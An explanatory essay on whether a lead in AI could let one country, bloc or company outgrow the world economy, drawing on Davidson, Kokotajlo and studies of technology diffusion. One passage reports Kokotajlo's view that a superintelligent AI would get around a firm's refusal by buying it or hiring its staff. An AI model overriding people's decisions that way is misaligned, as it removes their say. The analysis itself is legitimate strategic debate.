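| 7 months | 3.5 months | 2 | 40% |
| 3.5 months | Under 8 weeks | 3 | 50% |
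| 1 month | 2 weeks | 8 | 73% |

The leader's share of world output rises by ten percentage points in the years before the last one, and by another 38 in the next 11 months. Real output can't become infinite, so growth must level off before the curve reaches that point, and the leader's peak share depends on how close to that point this happens. A similar curve fitted to 12,000 years of data reaches infinity by 2047, which is a good reason not to trust the curve's last few years.

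### From a lag in models to a lag in output

The weakest step in both versions of the calculation is the assumption that a country whose models are seven months behind also has an economy seven months behind. A country can use models it didn't build. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release, according to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. If the leader sells its best models abroad, its customers have no model lag.

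The leader's share of world output depends heavily on which other countries have access to its models. Suppose output doubles every three months with the models and the leader starts with a quarter of the world economy. Countries producing half of the remaining output get the models at once, and the others wait seven months. The leader's share then rises to 36 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if every other country had to wait. The share of the countries given early access rises from 37.5 to 54 per cent, and the share of those left waiting falls from 37.5 to 11. On these numbers, the leader and its allies as a group gain far more against outsiders than the leader alone gains against the rest of the world.

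Models that developers withhold from release extend the leader's technical lead. But while only a few hundred researchers can use them, they add little to national output unless those researchers produce something the rest of the economy can use.

The model also treats output as a single quantity that each country produces by itself, but countries trade and make different things that others need.

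### Davidson's case for one country outgrowing the rest

Davidson returned to the question in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an openly speculative essay. It considers a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. The essay focuses on economics and leaves out the possibility that other countries might go to war to stop one country from pulling far ahead.

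This argument also assumes accelerating growth, but no lag. If each country's growth rate rises with its own output, a bigger economy grows faster, which makes it bigger still. Suppose one bloc has 60 per cent of world output and is growing at 30 per cent a year, while the other has 40 per cent and is growing at 20 per cent. On hyperbolic paths, the larger bloc's output would become infinite after 40 months and the smaller bloc's after 60, so the larger bloc's greater size has the same effect as a 20-month lead. Its share of world output reaches 67 per cent after 20 months, 75 per cent after 30 and 92 per cent after 38.

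The leader needs to start with more than half of world output for the argument to work in its favour, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. If the US tried to grow on its own with 25 per cent of world output, the countries producing the other 75 per cent could form a bloc and outgrow it.

Davidson thinks the US could get there through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would put the US at about 70 per cent. Eight times the current US share of 25 per cent would be more than the world produces, so the eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's. But by the share formula, a seven-month lag would produce a rise that large only if output doubled about every ten weeks. The US and its allies have an easier route, because together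 they already produce more than half of world output.

Davidson doesn't find it decisive that no country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips, for instance, requires machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the US would lose a great deal of output if it had to reinvent them. But if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half. It would regain its old level in about 19 months if its output doubled every year, or about seven weeks if it doubled every month. A leader could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate better terms.

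A bloc might also fail to form because its members fear the precedent. If countries with 51 per cent of world output can leave the rest behind, members with 26 per cent could later do the same to their partners. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

### Why diffusion is the hardest objection

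Davidson finds the objection from technological diffusion much harder to answer. The leader has to discover new technologies, while others can copy them, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the US in the twentieth century. OpenAI's announcement of o1 made similar systems easier to build. Followers can also train on the outputs of any AI the leader sells and take apart any robot or chip.

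Companies would also profit from expanding production abroad. AGI would give the US a huge supply of mental work, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are in other countries, and the two are worth far more together. American AI companies would compete to sell advice to, say, German manufacturers, whose workers would use it to build robots in Germany. Those robots would build more robots there. If several American companies offered the same advice, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

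Gross domestic product counts output in the country where it is produced. A robot factory in Germany adds to German output, and the German government can tax it, even if its owner is American. So American companies could become far richer without the US producing a much larger share of the world's output.

To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make the country richer in the short run. American companies would lose revenue, perhaps to Chinese rivals, and voters might object to excluding other democracies. Forethought therefore concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world if it had over half of world output, accepted a temporary loss, coordinated its companies tightly and tried hard to stop diffusion. Davidson can imagine a small group doing this after a coup, but thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc extending its chip export controls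 to outgrow authoritarian countries.

A single company could coordinate more easily than a country, but it would start with a much smaller share of world output. Davidson supposes that a company acquires $1 trillion of machines and has nine months before rivals match its AI. If the number of machines doubled every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. If it doubled once a year, they would be worth $1.7 trillion. Davidson considers it plausible but unlikely that a company would outgrow the world.

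A country that did get far ahead might be able to keep its lead after growth slowed by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that produced 90 per cent of world output could use its temporary lead to claim most of the energy and materials in the solar system. Other countries could later match its technology but never its resources. This depends on technology that doesn't exist, and it's unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim much more than 60 per cent of these resources.

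### Whether copying would speed up too

The share formula depends only on the ratio of the lag, L, to the doubling time, D. If AI speeds up copying as much as it speeds up growth, the ratio stays the same and the leader's share doesn't grow as a result. Suppose the world economy starts growing 100 times as fast as today, so output doubles every 2.8 months, and the lag starts at seven months.

| How much faster copying becomes | New lag | Leader's share |
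|---|---|---|
| No faster | 7 months | 65% |
| 10 times | 3 weeks | 28% |
| 100 times | 2 days | 25% |

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expected something close to the first row. He was writing about military dominance, but his reasoning also applies to output. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which would not become 10 or 100 times faster just because technology did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, which is evidence against his view, but Kokotajlo replies that whole economies leak much more than AI projects do.

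Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the argument had made a serious mistake by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 12 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival discovers one a month, the lead is a year, but if everyone becomes ten times faster, the same 12 ideas give a lead of about five weeks.

A leader that kept all its discoveries secret could still hold its lead in time. The review compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car reaches each point three seconds after the first. If 90 per cent of the leader's progress comes from ideas that everyone shares, this acts like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the lead in seconds shrinks sharply. The fixed lag in the share formula therefore assumes a good deal of secrecy.

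In an online exchange about the 2025 essay, Kokotajlo argued that such secrecy would become possible once AI did the research. No person would hold the important secrets, so there would be nobody to bribe or recruit, and no human spy could join a team made up entirely of AI systems. Hacking would also get harder for a country with weaker AI. Foreign engineers could still buy a new product and take it apart, but this would take months, and the product would be obsolete by then.

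Davidson agreed that spying would decline but doubted that spying accounts for much diffusion, since products on sale and public announcements probably reveal more. Davidson also saw no reason why AI would speed up invention more than imitation, because the imitator starts with extra clues.

Kokotajlo and Davidson had been imagining different followers. Kokotajlo had pictured unassisted people trying to follow a superintelligent AI, and accepted that copying might become almost 100 times faster if other countries had equally good AI. Davidson had pictured European companies using American or Chinese AI. That left the case of a follower whose AI is six months behind. In *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, the leader at that stage does research roughly 100 times as fast as a project six months behind it. Davidson guessed that such a gap might equal having 1,000 times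 as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more capable.

Davidson conceded that Germany might then copy too slowly to keep up. But once AI software stopped improving so quickly, Germany would soon have AI about as good as the leader's, and it would have time to catch up if building robots and factories still took many years. Kokotajlo expects the two stages to overlap, so that a leader six months ahead would already control most of the useful production by the time the others got equally good AI.

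They also disagreed about existing companies. Davidson pointed out that a firm such as ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leader, wait six months and work with the follower. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI would get around the refusal, perhaps by buying the company or hiring away its staff.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly machines can build more machines. Davidson estimated in a 2025 essay that physical capital would double in about a year after AGI, and in the exchange was unsure whether this could fall below three months soon after a burst of AI progress. With a seven-month lag, a doubling time of one year gives the US 33 per cent of world output, and a doubling time of three months gives it 63 per cent. There is no evidence yet from an economy growing at either rate.

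The record of AI models gives Davidson's view some support. The lag fell from 14 months after GPT-4 to mostly between four and eight months while the frontier was speeding up, which suggests that copying also became faster. But during those years companies were selling most of their new models and people were still directing the research, so the record can't show what would happen if both changed.

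### How long countries take to adopt a technology

Output may not speed up this much. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that people and organisations will set the pace of change more than AI capabilities will. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but an AI system that finds promising drugs faster doesn't shorten clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

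*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person.

A lag of decades matters even when growth is slow. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900. A country 45 years behind on that path would have about 41 per cent of the leaders' output per person, while one seven months behind would have almost 99 per cent.

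Newer technologies have spread faster. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the research to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years, with large differences between technologies. It also estimated how intensively each technology was used in developing economies after they adopted it, compared with advanced economies. The last column converts these estimates into percentages.

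| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Use in developing economies relative to advanced ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 years | 98% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

The mobile figures are weaker evidence of a complete reversal than they appear. For 3G and 4G, the data count people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. The internet reached countries slightly faster than 3G did, yet developing economies used it less than half as intensively as advanced ones. The estimates also cover only the 57 per cent of country and technology pairs for which the method gave plausible and precise results.

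AI probably resembles the internet more than electricity, because it runs on networks and devices that many people already have. The speed of ChatGPT's arrival supports this. But WIPO found that only 12 per cent of Africans had access to 5G in 2023, compared with 74 per cent of Europeans, and a technology's arrival is weak evidence of how many firms have reorganised their work. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that even after a technology arrives, gaps between countries' levels of use close by an average of only 4 per cent a year. At that rate, it takes about 17 years to close half of a gap. The paper also found that gaps closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

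Slow adoption affects the share formula in two ways. It makes rapid doubling less likely, which reduces the value of any lead. It also breaks the link between the lag in models and the lag in output:

output lag = model lag + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

Suppose the leader needs three years to put a new model to full use and the model lag is seven months.

| Follower's adoption time | Output lag | Leader's share if output doubles yearly | Leader's share at 3% growth |
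|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | −5 months | 20% | 25% |
| 3 years | 7 months | 33% | 25% |
| 5 years | 31 months | 67% | 26% |

A follower that adopts AI a year sooner than the leader more than makes up for its weaker models, and the leader's share of world output falls. China's strategy of accepting somewhat older models and getting them into factories sooner relies on this effect. A follower that takes two years longer than the leader to adopt AI loses far more from slow adoption than from its model lag. But if growth stays near 3 per cent, neither case changes the leader's share by much more than a percentage point.

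The United States has the best models, but so far its economy is not growing faster than the world's. The IMF forecasts American growth of 2.3 per cent in both 2026 and 2027, compared with 3.1 and 3.4 per cent for the world (后, 2026, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*). Poorer countries usually grow faster, so a fairer comparison is with the advanced economies as a group, which the IMF expects to grow by 2.1 per cent in 2026. South Korea is forecast to grow by 3.3 per cent, thanks to strong foreign demand for its semiconductors. It has none of the leading models, but selling parts to the AI industry is evidently adding to its growth.
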